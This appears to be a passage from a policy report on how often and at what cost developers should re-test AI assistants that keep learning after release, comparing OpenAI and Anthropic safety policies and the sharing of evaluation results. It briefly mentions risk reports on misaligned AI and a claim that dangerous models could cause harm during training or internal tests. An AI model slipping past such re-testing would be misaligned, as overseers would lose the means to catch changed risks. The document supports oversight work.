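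According to a footnote, fine-tuned versions of models below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their ability has risen significantly. This exemption doesn't cover assistants built on GPT-6 Astra, because that model is already above the threshold in biology and cybersecurity.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes how OpenAI applies the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It says it may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. Weekly question sets would fit the "lighter-touch" description well.

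OpenAI gives further training, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents as examples of changes that could require a new report. It doesn't mention stored memory, though a broad reading of "use or integrations" might include it. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That makes sense if everyone is about to stop using the old model, but customers' assistants may stay on it and keep learning.

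Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old by the time the next report appears. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. An assistant that gradually becomes more capable at a customer's site would not clearly trigger this separate analysis.

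Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping. The section on misaligned AI in its August 2026 report focuses on two models and covers the others in only about a page. Grouping saves a lot of work and is reasonable for models with similar test results. The developer of the 1,000 assistants would first have to screen them to show that they are still similar.

None of these company policies sets a testing schedule for states that learn after release. OpenAI comes closest in its *Preparedness Framework*, where it treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may later do and promises to reassess its evaluations as needed. To apply this to adapted states, a developer would have to define what counts as a material change. It could require a light test after any new skill, tool or weight update, or after a set amount of new memory. A developer should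 write these triggers into its own programme because the published policies change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Some evaluators also want to stop tying tests to public releases. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm, because a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Hobbhahn was arguing for earlier tests, but testing at release also misses what an assistant later learns from its customer.

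### Who pays and who sees the results

It makes sense for the developer to pay for the tests, because it can freeze the assistants, remove their safeguards and restore earlier copies. It could pass on the $14,300 as a fee of about $1,200 a month per assistant. With a flat fee, the accountancy practice would pay for tests that mostly concern laboratories and security firms. With a fee based on risk, laboratories and security firms would pay more, but a high fee could push the riskiest customers towards open-weight models, which they can run without testing. The developer should therefore probably spread most of the cost across all its customers.

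Outside testers have much less money. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each costs over $150,000, so academic groups and even government institutes can lack the money for tests they have the skill to run. The article warns that the companies that build the models could end up doing almost all the testing. An outside check of adapted states could still be fairly cheap. Screening a random 50 of the 1,000 assistants at $600 each would cost $30,000 and show whether the developer's scores are reproducible.

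Evaluators who shared results would avoid paying for the same runs repeatedly. The article describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run the same test on overlapping sets of models. It recommends publishing the result of every question and run in a common format, such as the EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined.

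The saving would be smaller here, because nobody else needs the scores of one laboratory's assistant. Testers can reuse the base state's results, but this saves only $8,600 on a cyber exercise with 400 runs at $21.50 each. Sharing the tests themselves would save more. If four developers used the same virology questions, each would pay $0.2 million a year instead of $0.8 million. But each additional user makes the questions more likely to leak into training data. The developers would also share the same blind spots, so all four could miss the same kind of dangerous assistant.

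Confidentiality limits how much outsiders can publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a November 2026 arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A detailed report on an adapted state could also reveal a customer's private notes.

Developers could still publish totals without revealing the notes. The most useful would be the number of states they screened, the number they escalated, the number the experts judged dangerous, and the hours the experts spent. If a developer reported that experts had examined 200 flagged assistants and found three dangerous, others could replace the assumed precision of 15% with a measured 1.5% and budget for many more false alarms.
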